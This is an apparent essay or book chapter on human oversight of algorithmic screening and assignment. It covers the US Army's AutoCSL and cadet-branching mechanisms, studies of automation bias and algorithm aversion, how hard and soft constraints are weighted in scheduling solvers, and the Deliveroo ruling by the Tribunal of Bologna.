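People reviewed the algorithm's list before the final one went out. Saling described running the algorithm on a Thursday night and sending the ranked list to the branches, the parts of the Army, such as infantry or military intelligence, that manage their own officers' careers. Her team spent Friday morning asking the branches whether they wanted to move anybody, and had an approved list ready for the general by about two in the afternoon. A branch could nominate a promising officer it thought the algorithm had overlooked. Leaders made a little over a dozen substitutions.

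The reviewers had only a morning, but they already knew many of the officers and had an accepted way to add a name. Much screening lacks these strengths. If the ranked list continued below the cut-off, the reviewers could also see who had narrowly missed it.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army Command Assessment Program ‘turning heads’ in fourth year of leadership selections* called the output of the AutoCSL algorithm "a recommendation for who ought to be invited". That is a fair description for the officers on the list, but AutoCSL was a screening tool for those below the cut-off, who were not invited unless somebody nominated them.

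According to Federal News Network, the Army created the assessments partly because it had relied too much on evaluations written by officers' past supervisors. Yet AutoCSL uses only those evaluations to decide who may take the assessments. The old boards relied on them too, but they also had a page of administrative data and an official photograph, which was probably worth dropping.

### How wording can stand in for branch

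In one year the algorithm left out military intelligence officers, and people had to invite more than 30 officers it had missed. Major General Hope Rampy, who commands Army Human Resources Command, described the episode at a conference in autumn 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process*. She attributed the error to the wording of evaluation reports in certain branches. She did not name the year, but it was probably not 2023, when leaders made only a little over a dozen substitutions, unless the Army counted the two figures differently.

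Major Tom Malejko, the data scientist who led the work, said in 2023 that the team had kept branch, race and gender out of the training data and used them only to check the results for bias afterwards. The algorithm could still treat one branch differently from the others.

Suppose that past boards gave high scores to reports containing phrases like "best company commander in the brigade", and that most of the training reports came from branches where raters write that way. The decision trees will come to rely on such phrases. If a rater in military intelligence praises an equally good officer for an analysis that changed a general's plan, the report will get a lower score because such wording rarely appeared with high scores in the training data. The model has no field for branch, but the wording acts as a proxy for it, dividing the officers in nearly the same way.

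Leaving branch out may have made the error worse. An experienced board member knows that intelligence officers' reports have their own style and makes allowances for it. A model could in principle learn to do the same, but only if branch is one of its inputs. Otherwise it has to apply one standard of wording to everyone. The Army still had a decent reason to leave branch out, because a model given that input might also learn to favour the infantry outright.

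No one would have noticed the problem from the overall accuracy figure. Suppose military intelligence supplied 3% of all evaluations. A model that got all of those wrong and every other one right would be 97% accurate, slightly better than the figure the Army published.

The Army now retrains the algorithm on newer reports, and Rampy said it improved every year. MeriTalk reported that the number of wrongly excluded officers had dropped to fewer than five a year, while Task & Purpose wrote that people had added "a handful" in the latest year. But at the same conference, officials again listed ignoring an officer's branch among their protections against bias. After the military intelligence case, that protection doesn't seem enough on its own. Comparing the number of invitations each branch received with earlier years' numbers would probably have exposed the problem, though telling a small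 gap from chance takes the statistical tests used in an audit.

Retraining is also limited, because the team gains an example of a mistake when a branch adds a missing officer, but not when nobody notices that an officer is missing.

### Enlisted boards and the Air Force

At the 2025 conference, the Army also announced a software pilot for the boards that consider sergeants and other non-commissioned officers for promotion. Those boards have to give a merit score to every soldier they consider, including many with no real prospect of promotion. The software is meant to reduce that work by checking whether soldiers meet prerequisites, such as particular schooling or experience, and by scoring evaluation reports.

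Checking a fact in a soldier's record is a very different job for a reviewer from checking a prediction. One telephone call can settle whether a soldier has completed a course or the record is wrong. Calling a soldier "not really competitive", in Malejko's phrase, is a prediction about what a board would think, and the only good way to check it is to let a board read the file. Malejko said people could override the computer at every step. The Army also said it needed further authority from Congress before it could use the software on officers' promotion boards.

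By May 2026, the Air Force was experimenting with AI in officers' promotion boards. Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, its senior enlisted leader, named promotion-board screening and ranking among the new uses of AI, Military Times reported. But he said that in the current experiments the service was "not letting AI pick" officers and was automating background work so that a person could easily see the important points. He gave no results from the experiments.

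Even preparing files can cause harm. A program that condenses a ten-page record into half a page is screening the record. A board member can find a dropped sentence only by going back to the original, and she first has to suspect that something was left out, just as a branch has to suspect that an officer is missing.

### What an override rate hides

The number of officers reviewers added to AutoCSL's list fell from more than 30 to fewer than five. AutoCSL may well have improved, but the number would also fall if reviewers had started to trust the list and stopped looking for missing names. Override counts alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

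Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a manager overrides five. Assume that replacing a wrong recommendation always corrects the error, and that replacing a right one always introduces an error.

| What the manager does | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors left | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |
| Overrides five wrong recommendations | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
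| Overrides five at random, on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14 | 5% |
| Overrides five right recommendations | 0 | 5 | 15 | 5% |

Suppose nine in ten of a system's recommendations are right, and two managers each override 5% of all recommendations. The first overrides only wrong recommendations and halves the number of errors, while the second overrides only right ones and raises it by half. Choosing overrides at random is almost as bad as overriding only right ones, because most of the overridden recommendations would have been right. A manager therefore needs a stronger reason to override a more accurate system.

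If W recommendations are wrong, and the manager corrects c of them but wrongly overrides s correct ones, W − c + s errors remain. Her review helps only if c is larger than s. To find out whether it does, an employer has to estimate both numbers, because the override rate gives only their sum.

To measure whether reviewers catch errors, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, calls this a serious obstacle to proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on a system, because that requires knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. It concludes that expert testimony is the only workable method for now.

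Employers are better placed than courts to test whether reviewers catch errors, because they can create cases with known answers. An employer could put an expired certificate into a practice plan, tell managers that such tests happen, and count how many notice it. It should also include good recommendations that look odd, because otherwise the managers who reject the most will score best.

Overrides are harder to count in assignment because one override usually moves several people. In the example of the four technicians, the manager corrected B's certificate and ran the search again, which changed the places of A, B and C. The employer could record that as one override, as three changed assignments or, because the manager accepted the new plan, as no override. So two employers could report very different override rates for the same conduct.

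### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's advice without enough scrutiny, so that wrong recommendations go through. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person, so that right recommendations get replaced. The same manager can show both tendencies. She may approve forty routine postings with little scrutiny, then overrule the system about somebody she has known for years, and be wrong in both cases.

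*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent evidence that people follow biased advice. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), the study asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to computer systems analyst, with or without recommendations from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the experimenters varied how strongly the recommendations favoured one group. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports 1,526 screening scenarios, about three per person.

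Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices were equally biased, and when the recommendations were severely biased, their choices were only slightly less so, HR Dive reported. Kyra Wilson, the lead author, said that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases", but the results for severe bias suggest that many people also accepted obvious bias.

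*BiasLab* (2026), a later study of language models' leanings, cites the experiment as finding that people chose the favoured candidates *up to* 90% of the time, so the 90% figure is a maximum. TechRepublic's headline omits "up to" and calls the participants recruiters, whereas the university calls them only people.

The candidates were equally qualified, so participants who followed the advice never picked a worse one. The harm lay in the pattern across many choices, and each participant made only three, too few to see it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that advice steers people who have no reason of their own to choose, but weaker evidence about whether they would let an obvious mistake through.

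A larger experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre seems at first to suggest the opposite. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023, about half from human resources and half from banking. The human resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to.

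The applicants were real people who had already done the relevant task, which in the hiring version was adding up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Deciders earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, so the experiment had a right answer, unlike the Washington study. Some deciders had no AI. Others had a "generic" system, which used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" system without those two inputs. Both systems graded each characteristic as well as the applicant overall. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

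Deciders mostly relied on their own judgment. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either system, and those with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their subjects showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. In an earlier summary, the EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

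The advice still changed who was chosen. People deciding without AI somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic system, which also led to discrimination against Italians. Despite the warning, people followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one.

These findings are compatible, because deciders can reject a biased system's advice often and still be swayed by it. Suppose deciders see 100 pairs, each with a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, and choose the woman in 52 when unaided. If a biased system grades the man higher every time and deciders follow it in 55 pairs, they choose only 45 women. An override log would make these deciders look independent, since they rejected the advice in almost half the cases. Women have still lost seven places because the advice always favored the man.

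The experiment may make the deciders look worse than they were, for two reasons. First, the systems had learned from the same pool of 528 applicants that the deciders were judging, and the researchers did not keep a separate group for testing, so the systems' advantage was probably larger than an employer could expect from a real product. Second, a short profile of age, income and education is a weak guide to how well someone adds up numbers, so a human resources manager might reasonably have doubted that any system could predict it.

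The gap between 55% and 90% probably reflects differences in the tasks more than in the people. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the applicants differed in ways that mattered to the deciders, who had just written down their preferences. In the Washington study, participants chose between equally good candidates and had no obvious reason to disagree with the recommendation.

### Good systems and inattentive reviewers

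How closely people check may also depend on how good they think the system is. In a 2022 Columbia University dissertation, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran experiments on recruiters with AI of differing quality, and described the effect he found as "falling asleep at the wheel". According to the summary in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had higher-quality AI.

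This raises doubts about the usual plan of improving the software and keeping an experienced person on hand to catch rare mistakes. It also applies to AutoCSL. Branches had good reason to check the list closely in a year when more than 30 officers were missing from it, but they have much less reason after several years with fewer than five. If the wording of reports changes again, errors could return when reviewers are least prepared to catch them.

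Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports a similar effect from his own experiments. Over time, people relied more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The essay, written for policymakers, gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. But employers should worry about a system that fails after building a good record.

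### What happens when reviewers go looking

Kaya and Bogers also carried out a field study of recruiters who do not see candidates' names, photographs or gender. The recruiters work for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where they find suitable candidates for a vacancy and contact them. Since 2023, software has shown them 100 recommended CVs when they start work on a vacancy. They can use or ignore this list, and either way they can search the full database of more than 180,000 CVs.

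The study covers 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the recommendations for only 37,070 of them. For each way of choosing, Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which available women were chosen by the rate for available men. A ratio below 1 means that women were less likely to be chosen.

| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the software's list, with no human choice | 0.70 |
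| By a recruiter, from the software's list | 0.79 |
| By a recruiter's own search, after skipping the list | 0.81 |
| By a recruiter's own search, after looking at the list | 0.88 |
| From the list and the later search combined | 0.85 |

The candidates recruiters chose from the list were closer to parity than the list itself, and those they then found through their own searches were closest. If Jobindex had given recruiters only the list, with no search box, much of this correction would have been impossible. This is good evidence for giving reviewers access to the whole pool and time to search it.

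This is not evidence that AI and recruiters together always beat recruiters alone. The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty and industry, so the jobs with a ratio of 0.88 may have differed in other ways from those with a ratio of 0.81. Comparing the list with the later search in the same jobs avoids that problem, but a recruiter who had already taken several men from the list may have wanted a more varied group. Parity is also not the same as accuracy, and Kaya and Bogers did not know who got hired. But they found that jobs with ratios closer to parity drew slightly more positive replies from candidates, so the recruiters do not seem to have given up suitable candidates for balance.

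### From hiring to assignment

All these experiments and field results concern hiring or lending. AutoCSL is closer to assignment, because the officers already belong to the Army and are competing for particular posts, but it is not a controlled test. How well the hiring results carry over to assignment depends on the result.

The tie-breaking effect should carry over well from hiring to assignment. Managers who assign people often face near-equal choices, as when C and D both score 6 in P2, and a recommendation that always leans the same way could decide hundreds of them without anyone making a visible mistake. The low rate of agreement in the Joint Research Centre's experiment is less likely to carry over. A manager who plans shifts every week gets to know the software, and whether she agrees with it will depend on its record with her own staff. Such frequent use may also make growing reliance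 a bigger danger in assignment than in hiring, where a manager may fill only a few posts a year.

Reviewers who know the candidates can catch errors that others would miss, but they are also prone to favouritism. The branches could spot missing officers because they knew them, which a recruiter with 180,000 CVs could never do. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German deciders preferred Germans and Italian deciders preferred Italians, even though the candidates were strangers described in six lines of text. A squadron commander who overrides the system for an officer he once served with may have information that the system lacks, or may just like the officer.

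One clear advantage of assignment is that the employer knows exactly who was in the pool. Software that fills three posts from four technicians can show who was left out and which rule or score decided it. An employer hiring from the open market can do this for applicants, but not for people who never saw the advertisement.

Feedback also tends to be quicker. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed after the experiment complained that they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well. A ward manager, by contrast, finds out within days if a night shift had nobody who could run the dialysis machine, though she still doesn't learn which nurse left off the roster would have been a better choice.

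### What seems to help

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, correcting the system before anyone used it reduced bias more than relying on people to resist it. Removing gender from the inputs eliminated the gender gap in deciders' choices, while warning deciders about the generic system did not stop its bias from affecting the results. However, the fair system did not remove the preference for one nationality. Removing an input can also fail when other data carries the same information, as the military intelligence case illustrates.

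Explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check, according to a Stanford University analysis cited by Spatola. These conditions are narrower than vendors tend to suggest. When Gaudeul and colleagues gave deciders a grade for every characteristic, they still treated the fair and the discriminatory system alike. A manager can confirm with one call that a certificate has expired, but she has no way to check a chart showing how forty factors contributed to a score of 5.

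The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's interviews asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They believed they could judge an applicant's particular circumstances better than a system could, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that decision-makers should see data on their own performance and possible biases. For assignment, a useful rule might be that managers override the system when they know a relevant fact it lacks, and write that fact down. A manager who only feels that the score is wrong would ask a colleague to look at the case. This would make favouritism harder to hide, though it would not stop it.

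Asking a reviewer to decide before she sees the advice can show how much the software influences her. It might also reduce errors, because her first judgement cannot have come from the system. Spatola's finding that direct answers lead to reliance gives this idea some indirect support, but neither of the studies with the most detailed results tests it. Gaudeul and colleagues asked every decider for general preferences at the start, including those who had no AI, so the study had no comparison group for this step. At Jobindex, the searches that came closest to parity took place after recruiters had looked at the list, which is the reverse order. An employer should therefore run its own test of this approach before relying on it to reduce errors.

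Screening software is meant to save reviewers from judging everyone, but a reviewer can still judge a sample that includes people the software rejected. The sample should mix their files with those of people who passed and leave out the scores, so that she does not know whom the software rejected.

The way an employer samples excluded people affects which errors it finds. Suppose the software has wrongly dropped 20 of 1,000 excluded people. A random sample of 50 would contain one of them on average, and none about 36% of the time. Suppose instead that the mistakes are concentrated, as they were in military intelligence, and that 30 of the 60 excluded officers in one branch should have received an invitation. Five files drawn from that branch would include at least one of the 30 about 97% of the time. An employer that checks a few files from every branch, site or job group will usually find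 a concentrated error like this with little work. It will still miss most scattered mistakes, such as B's certificate, unless someone also checks each person left without a post.

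## Rules the system must obey and preferences it may trade

A manager approving 120 names may miss an expired certificate, while a program that checks every name against a list will apply the requirement the same way each time. Employers therefore write many of their requirements into the software, and for each one they have to decide whether the software may ever break it.

A plan that breaks a hard constraint, such as the certificate rule, is unacceptable however high it scores. Breaking a soft constraint only lowers the score. With soft constraints added, the objective, or the quantity that the software maximises, becomes

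total score − Σ w_k · v_k, summed over all preferences k,

where v_k is 1 if the plan breaks preference k and 0 if it does not, and w_k is the penalty for breaking it. This puts a technician's wish to stay near home on the same scale as skill in a post, so a large enough gain in skill will always outweigh the wish. No gain in skill can outweigh a hard constraint.

An employer can express the same concern as a rule, a penalty or a goal. A hospital that worries about night work can forbid more than three night shifts a week, deduct a point from a roster's score for every night shift above three, or tell the software to find the roster with the fewest night shifts. The law settles some of these choices, and the employer has to make the rest.

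### What a rule costs

Adding a rule can lower the best total the system can reach. For the four technicians, the certificate requirement lowered it from 22 to 21. An employer can measure the effect of any rule by running the search twice, once with the rule and once without.

How much a rule lowers the best possible total depends on which other rules are in force. Suppose the employer also forbids anyone to work two turns in a row in P1, and A worked the last one. On its own, this rule doesn't lower the total, because the plan worth 22 already puts A in P2. Combined with the certificate rule, it leaves only C and D for P1, and the best plan becomes C in P1, A in P2 and D in P3, worth 20. Dropping the certificate rule would bring the total back to 22, so that rule now lowers the total by two points instead of one.

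A good reason not to write a safety rule as a penalty is that adding another rule can lead the software to break it. Suppose whoever set up the software made the certificate a soft constraint with a penalty of 1.5. At first the software obeys it, because sending B to P1 would give 22 − 1.5 = 20.5, which is less than the 21 from the best plan that respects the certificate. Everyone at the firm may come to believe the rule is absolute. When the employer adds the rule about consecutive turns, the best plan that respects the certificate is worth only 20, so the software sends B to P1 without a certificate, even though nobody has changed the certificate setting.

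A rule can be worth keeping even if it lowers the scores a lot, because the scores measure how well people do the work and leave out what happens if an unqualified person touches a live cable.

### When no plan satisfies every rule

If another rule requires at least two years' service for P1, and C and D both joined last year, no plan can fill all three posts without breaking a rule. B lacks the certificate, A has just done a turn, and C and D are too new.

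A solver can prove that no plan satisfies every rule, and some solvers can also list a small set of rules that conflict. They can't determine which of those rules matters least, so someone has to relax one of them or leave the post empty.

| What gives way | Who takes P1 | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate | B | 22 |
| No two turns running | A | 21 |
| Two years' service | C | 20 |
| The requirement to fill P1 | Nobody | 14 |

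If the employer decides by the total alone, it will waive the certificate, which is probably the worst option on the list. Asking A to do another turn carries a one-point penalty and may do no harm beyond annoying A. Putting C in P1 might be safe if an experienced colleague works alongside, but the scores don't account for that. Leaving P1 empty scores very badly in the table but may be right if the work can wait a week.

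A waiver is therefore a decision about who carries a burden or a risk, and a named person with the power to make that decision needs to grant it. The operations manager can presumably excuse A from the rule about turns. If the certificate is a legal requirement, neither she nor her director can waive it. Whoever grants a waiver should also state which person and post it covers and when it ends, because a waiver without an end date becomes the new rule.

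Many systems never report that a problem has no solution, because their designers have turned every rule into a soft constraint with a very large penalty. On a busy ward, a roster with one flaw is more useful than an error message. But if each of the three rules about P1 carries a penalty of 100, the software will again break the certificate rule, since that gives the highest score, and produce a complete plan with B in P1. Nobody is then accountable for waiving the rule unless someone reads the list of violations and accepts responsibility for that one.

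### Weights decide who moves

The choice of a weight can determine which person has to leave home. Suppose that, in the earlier example of four technicians with only the certificate rule in force, P1 is in another city and the other posts are local. A has a child in school and has asked to stay. The employer treats this request as a soft constraint with penalty w.

Sending A to P1 gives a total of 21 − w, and the best alternative, sending C, gives 20. A therefore moves if w is 0.5, and C moves if w is 1.5. The two cases differ only in w, which is somebody's view of how many points a child's schooling is worth, while the twelve scores, the certificates and the wishes stay the same.

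Suppose C looks after an elderly parent and has also asked to stay, with the same penalty. The plans that send A and C are now worth 21 − w and 20 − w, so A moves again even when w is 1.5. But the employer could also send D, who has asked for nothing, and put A in P2 and C in P3, for a total of 17. Once w rises above 4, the software chooses D, who has the lowest score of anyone in P1. The person who raised the weight probably wanted to be kind to families and may not have thought about D.

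An employer can avoid setting such a number by ranking its aims, for example meeting as many family requests as possible and only then looking at scores. This is easier to explain to staff, but it has the same effect as giving family requests a very large weight, so D would have to move even if D could barely do the job. Either way, the person who makes the choice should be able to defend it to A, C and D. Before that person approves a weight, the analyst should show them who would move at several values.

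### Four places to enforce a rule

An eligibility filter removes pairings of people and posts before the search begins. For the certificate rule, a well-built filter removes only the pairing of B with P1, so B remains available for the other posts. A crude filter removes B from the pool entirely. This error would go unnoticed with everyone at work, because B gets no post under either filter. If A fell ill, the well-built filter would allow a plan worth 17, with C in P1, B in P2 and D in P3, but the crude filter would leave only two people for three posts.

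Filters also go wrong when the written test is narrower than the real requirement. Berg and Johnston (2025), in *AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), describe a firm that would have considered any qualified engineer. Its software rejected an applicant from a prestigious university because his engineering degree was a Bachelor of Arts, not a Bachelor of Science. Berg and Johnston call this a low-level risk that is easy to fix, but someone has to notice the error first.

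A solver constraint forbids a pairing during the search. An analyst can switch the constraint off and run the search again to see how much it worsens the overall assignment and whom it affects. The solver enforces every constraint in its code, but it cannot enforce a rule that somebody forgot to include.

A separate rule-checker examines the finished plan. For the technicians, it would confirm that each post has one person, that nobody has two posts, and that whoever is in P1 will hold a valid certificate on the day the work starts. Checking a plan is far easier than finding one, so the checker can be a short program that somebody outside the project can read. It should run again after every manual change, such as those US Air Force assignment teams have made, because the algorithm's own constraints don't apply to changes made after it has run.

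If the checker reads the same personnel file as the solver, it will repeat any mistake in that file and wrongly confirm that B has no certificate. A checker that checks with the body that issued the certificate could find the error. The extra connection is probably worth building for the few facts that decide whether someone gets a post.

The employer must also decide what the software does when someone tries to save a plan that breaks a rule. It can block the change, which suits a legal licence requirement, or accept the change and log who made it and why, which suits a limit on consecutive shifts. If the software blocks every breach, a ward manager who can't enter a necessary swap will arrange it by telephone, and the official roster will be wrong. If it accepts and logs every breach, people can easily click through a serious one along with a dozen trivial ones.

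### Checking a language model's plans

The rule-checker is more important for schedules made by language models than for those made by solvers. In the ASTOR and SCHEDBench tests described earlier, models working without a solver usually failed to produce a valid schedule.

Checking each schedule and asking the model to try again if it fails helps less on hard problems, where the failures are concentrated. The best model in SCHEDBench, GPT-5.5, succeeded in 55.9% of cases, so if each attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, three attempts would produce at least one valid schedule about 91% of the time. On hard nurse rosters, however, the models' average success rate was 1.7%. At that rate, even 40 attempts would produce at least one valid schedule only about half the time.

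Leaving the search to a solver largely avoids this problem, but a model that turns a manager's request into code may still leave out a rule or misread one. For example, "no more than three nights in a row" might become "no more than three nights a week". The solver will then optimize the schedule under the wrong rules.

Whoever writes the checker should work from the employer's rulebook, without using the model's translation of it. They can test the checker by giving it plans that each deliberately break one rule and confirming that it catches every one. This takes an afternoon for a small set of rules and needs repeating whenever the rules change. A checker can't check a rule like "put someone suitable on the night shift" until a person has defined "suitable".

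### How the US Army assigns cadets to branches

The US Army assigns each graduating cadet to a branch, such as infantry, aviation or military intelligence, which shapes the rest of the cadet's career. It uses one system for its academy at West Point and another for the Reserve Officer Training Corps (ROTC), which trains officers at civilian universities. Together they place about 70% of new Army officers. The Army's experience at West Point is one of the best-documented cases of an employer finding that its software broke a rule the employer cared about.

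The rule for assigning West Point cadets to Army branches is that merit comes first. The academy ranks them on an order of merit list, which combines academic, physical and military performance. *Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) reports that until the late 1970s, cadets gathered in an auditorium, heard their names called in order of merit, and chose from the branches that still had room. A cadet who missed a place in aviation would have known that everyone who took one ranked higher.

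In 2006 the Army added a second aim, to keep officers for longer. For up to a quarter of the places in each branch, cadets could gain priority by agreeing to serve three extra years. On the new form, cadets ranked the branches and separately ticked those for which they would accept the longer term.

Suppose a cadet ranked aviation first and engineering second on the form, and ticked aviation. The form did not show whether she preferred aviation with three extra years to engineering without them. The Army might send her to aviation for the longer term when she would have preferred engineering, and give the engineering place to somebody below her on the list.

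Economists call this a priority reversal, which occurs when a cadet prefers another cadet's combination of branch and term to her own, even though she has higher priority for the other cadet's branch. Some reversals are visible from the forms, as when two cadets get the same branch and only the one with higher priority has to serve the extra years. Others, like the aviation case, depend on preferences that cadets were never asked to state on the form.

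Sönmez and Switzer pointed out these faults in 2013 and proposed a replacement, but the Army kept its system. Greenberg and colleagues give three reasons. The visible failures were rare, the Army could correct them afterwards by cancelling the extra years, and nobody could verify the other failures without information the Army did not collect. The last reason should worry auditors, because the design of the form made part of the problem impossible to detect.

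The Army changed the mechanism for the class of 2020. Each branch now rated cadets high, medium or low, and ranked them by rating first and merit second. The Army also extended the advantage for volunteers from the reserved quarter of a branch's places to all of them. It then imposed the extra years on the volunteers with the lowest priority, up to a quarter of the branch's places. Cadets could therefore gain priority by volunteering and never have to serve the extra time.

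An example adapted from Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez's *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design* (2021) shows the effect. A branch has two places, only one of which can carry the longer term. Cadets X, Y and Z all want the branch. They have the same rating, but X ranks highest on merit and Z lowest.

| Cadet | Volunteers for three extra years | Result under the 2020 mechanism | Result under the 2021 mechanism |
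|---|---|---|---|
| X | No | No place | Place, normal term |
| Y | Yes | Place, normal term | Place, three extra years |
| Z | Yes | Place, three extra years | No place |

Under the 2020 mechanism, Y and Z both move ahead of X by volunteering to serve extra years. Only Z, who has lower priority than Y, has to serve them. Y therefore gets the place X wanted, without extra years, despite ranking below X. The Army can't fix this by cancelling anyone's extra years, because X would still have no place in the branch.

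Greenberg and colleagues found that 75 of the 1,089 cadets in the class of 2020 were involved in visible priority reversals, compared with an average of about 20 a year in the previous six classes. Many cadets understood the problem. One wrote in a survey that they had to "play games to avoid force branching", meaning being assigned to a branch they did not want. The academy ran a trial round so that cadets could see their likely results and revise their choices, but another cadet complained that it had only caused panic.

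For the class of 2021, the Army let cadets rank each combination of branch and term. For example, a cadet can now rank aviation on normal terms first, engineering on normal terms second and aviation with extra years third. The software fills the ordinary places in each branch strictly by priority and gives cadets who volunteer for extra years an advantage only for the reserved places. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this is the only mechanism that meets five conditions drawn from the Army's aims, including no priority reversals and no benefit from misstating one's preferences. The Army adopted it for both West Point and ROTC.

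Greenberg and colleagues ran the preferences of the 994 cadets in the class of 2021 through both older mechanisms. The 2006 mechanism produced 29 priority reversals and the 2020 mechanism produced 204. The comparison assumes that cadets would have filled in the old forms honestly, which many in the class of 2020 did not do. It is still strong evidence that the mechanism was at fault.

The new rule also makes an individual result easy to check. A cadet who wanted military intelligence on normal terms and missed out needs to know her own position in the branch's order and that of the lowest-ranked cadet who got in on those terms. If she ranks higher, the Army has broken its own rule. She can check this without understanding the algorithm or seeing anyone's file, but the Army has to publish the cut-off for each set of terms, because somebody ranked below her may properly hold a reserved place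 in return for three extra years of service.

Technician A has no such check. In the plan worth 22, A has the highest score for P1 but B gets the post. The employer has broken no rule, because it promised only to maximise the total. The cadet's check is also limited, because it doesn't test whether the branch's rating is correct. A cadet whom the branch wrongly rated medium could lose her place even if every later step was done correctly.

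### What stability costs

Avoiding priority reversals is a form of the stability introduced earlier. Within that limit, the Army still had to weigh longer service against a good fit between cadets and branches. If every volunteer can rank above every non-volunteer, more officers serve extra years, but branches must accept more people they rated poorly.

Greenberg and colleagues used the preferences of the class of 2021 to simulate three versions of the advantage given to cadets who volunteer to serve extra years. With 15% of places reserved, 38, 47 or 55 cadets would owe extra years, depending on the version. With 65% reserved, between 65 and 118 would. The Army raised the reserved share from 25% to 35% and chose the middle version, which doesn't let cadets with a low rating overtake better-rated ones by volunteering. The branches had opposed giving low-rated cadets any more power.

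The economists left these choices to the Army, which probably helped their proposal. In *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), Sönmez recalls that Army officers had dismissed an earlier design by Switzer that also changed an Army policy unrelated to the faults he had found.

Other researchers think designers give up too much for stability. Bertsimas and Gao (2025), in *Should We Relax Stability in Matching Markets?*, criticize an "almost religious devotion" to it. They cite an experiment with more than 16,000 pupils and 90 schools in which total transport costs differed by at most 0.13% between stable plans. A school district that insists on full stability therefore has almost no room to shorten bus journeys.

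Bertsimas and Gao's method starts from a stable plan and lets policy-makers trade some of that stability for another aim. They measure the lost stability by counting blocking pairs, each an applicant and a school that would both rather have each other than their assigned match. In a simulation of Boston's schools, they cut average travel by more than 20% while allowing as few as 5% blocking pairs. In a simulated match of doctors to hospitals, allowing a similar share put about 10% more couples in the same place.

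These are large gains, and an armed force that wants to keep married couples together might well find them attractive. But 5% could mean a lot of disappointed people. If it means 5% of the roughly 80,000 possible pairings in the Boston simulation, it comes to about 4,000 blocking pairs, although one pupil may belong to several. The simulations also take people's preferences as given. Once applicants know that the system may pass them over to save on transport, some may misstate what they want, as cadets did in the class of 2020.

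Allowing some reversals weakens accountability because it makes a broken promise harder to recognise. A single reversal proves a fault if the rule allows none, but if it allows 5%, a cadet who finds that someone ranked below her has the place she wanted can't tell whether the Army made a mistake or chose to trade her place away. An employer that relaxes stability could reduce this problem by identifying everyone in a blocking pair and telling them which aim took precedence.

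### A rule that allowed no excuses

A rule can also do harm when the software applies it to everyone in the same way. The best-known example is a case that three unions in the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, brought against the Italian arm of Deliveroo, a food delivery firm. The Tribunal of Bologna ruled against the company on 31 December 2020.

Deliveroo's riders booked their shifts a week at a time. Those with the best statistics could start booking at 11 a.m. on Monday, and the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when many of the good shifts had gone. This resembled the Army's auditorium, except that riders earned their place in the queue through two scores, one for reliability and one for how often they worked at peak times. Riders lost reliability points if they didn't turn up for a booked shift or cancelled it less than 24 hours ahead.

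The system took no account of the reason, so riders on strike lost points in the same way as riders who had overslept. The court held that this was indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The case concerned strikes, which the court treated as an expression of protected beliefs, but it said the same reasoning applied to riders who were ill or caring for a sick child. It ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling. Deliveroo had by then stopped using the booking system.

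Deliveroo argued that the unions had not identified any rider who had lost work by striking. The court considered it enough that the system could have this effect. That seems right for a rule built into software, because a rider who fears losing next week's shifts may decide not to strike, and that harm won't appear in any statistics.

The court also noted that Deliveroo made two exceptions, for riders who had an accident on the preceding shift and for app failures. The firm could therefore take reasons into account. This undermines the common defence that a system treats people alike because it cannot do otherwise.

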